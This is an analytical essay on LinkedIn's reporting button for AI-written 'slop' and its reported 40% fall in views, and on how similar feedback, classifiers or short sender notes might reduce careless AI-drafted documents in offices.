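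More than a million people clicked LinkedIn's "seems like AI slop" option in its first two weeks, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*. CNN's *Even LinkedIn is getting tired of your AI-written posts* (2026) instead reports a million clicks, which fewer people could have made. LinkedIn has more than 1.3 billion registered users, so less than 0.1% of them used the option on either count. The site also began to notify authors when their posts attracted many reports, according to Tsuchimoto (2026), in *LinkedIn、「AIスロップらしい」報告ボタンの利用が100万回超え 閲覧数は4割減少* ("Use of LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' report button passes one million, views fall 40%").

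Former journalists and social media specialists now help train the classifier. Another team, whose members CNN calls "content therapists", advises executives and other prominent users. When someone asks why an AI-written post did badly, a team member may hand it back and ask, "Did you enjoy reading this?"

### What the 40% measures

LinkedIn has published one measure of success. In August, Srinivasan said views of posts the site classed as slop had fallen 40% from a few weeks earlier. CNN was still quoting that figure in mid-October.

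The fall in views is probably real. But it mostly reflects LinkedIn showing these posts to fewer people, which doesn't mean that people are writing less slop. The figure also leaves out slop that the classifier misses. If the classifier recognised half of the slop that people saw, a 40% fall in that half would reduce the total by only 20%. However, better detection would add posts to the count, so views of any given sloppy post may have fallen by more than 40%.

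In late August, a columnist asked in TechRadar's *Over a million people have clicked LinkedIn's "seems like AI slop" button* why his feed was still full of slop. One man's feed proves little, but his question was about what readers notice, which LinkedIn's figure doesn't measure. Repeating Pangram's count would be a better test because it wouldn't depend on LinkedIn's definition of slop.

### From a public feed to an inbox

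People post on LinkedIn to attract readers, so the site's main way to discourage careless AI posts is to take most of those readers away. But the planning manager's proposal goes to eight named people who have to decide about October, so hiding it from them would make no sense.

A report button would also work differently with so few readers. LinkedIn can wait until many strangers have complained about a post. If two of eight department heads report a proposal, the manager can probably guess who they were. A junior employee would hesitate to report a vice president. Some reports would be wrong, and a colleague who had written every word would resent the accusation.

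Careless documents would be even harder to catch with a classifier. It might learn to detect documents that could have come from any company, but many useful office documents are generic, and it couldn't detect that a proposal lacks a sales forecast. Training it would also mean letting people or software read confidential files.

LinkedIn's notices to authors would work better in an office. A sender may never learn that a document wasted people's time, and so has little reason to take more care with the next one. An office could ask readers one private question, such as whether the document told them what they needed. The question shouldn't mention AI, because a document can be useless whether or not AI wrote it. The answers could go only to the sender, perhaps combined across ten documents so that the sender couldn't identify individual readers.

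Microsoft could easily replace the rewriting tool in Word with a proofreader, as LinkedIn did, but Word users would lose more. A LinkedIn post is supposed to express the writer's own view, while plenty of people have good reasons to let an AI draft a routine report. That spring, Microsoft had instead added a new drafting mode to Word.

A manager who receives an empty document can easily ask the sender the content therapists' question, "Did you enjoy reading this?" The question is slightly unkind, because a sender who hasn't read the document can't answer it.

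### Sending less

None of this research tests a rule about what people should send. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* comes closest, suggesting that people attach a short "handoff summary" to AI-supported work. The summary would name the person accountable, state what the AI contributed and who checked what, list the open questions and say what the recipient should do. The paper also suggests that an AI could draft the summary from the work history and the sender could confirm it. That would save time, but a sender who doesn't read the work itself may not read the summary either.

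Sending the prompt with the document, or instead of it, would be harder to fake and would show readers at once what the sender had put in. But a prompt can include private remarks, and a long exchange with an AI can be more tedious to read than the document it produces. If Copilot also drew on company files, the prompt would leave out that material. The planning manager's prompt didn't mention the forecast, so reading the prompt instead would save her readers time but wouldn't tell them when the forecast would be ready.

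A short note in the sender's own words seems more promising. She could use it to explain what she wants readers to decide, what she knows that they don't, and what she hasn't checked. If the note took her five minutes to write, AI would still save her 50 minutes instead of 55. If it also cut the extra time for each of the eight readers from ten minutes to two, they would lose 16 minutes in total, and the company would save 34 minutes overall instead of losing 25. If the note were as vague as the proposal, the company would lose 30 minutes.

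These are made-up numbers, but a company could replace them with real ones in a month. It could ask half of its teams to put such a note at the top of every AI-drafted document, then ask recipients in both groups how long they spent and whether they needed to go back to the sender. It should also count the documents, because some senders may find that they have nothing to put in the note, and others may find that the note covers everything and they don't need to send the other 1,200 words.
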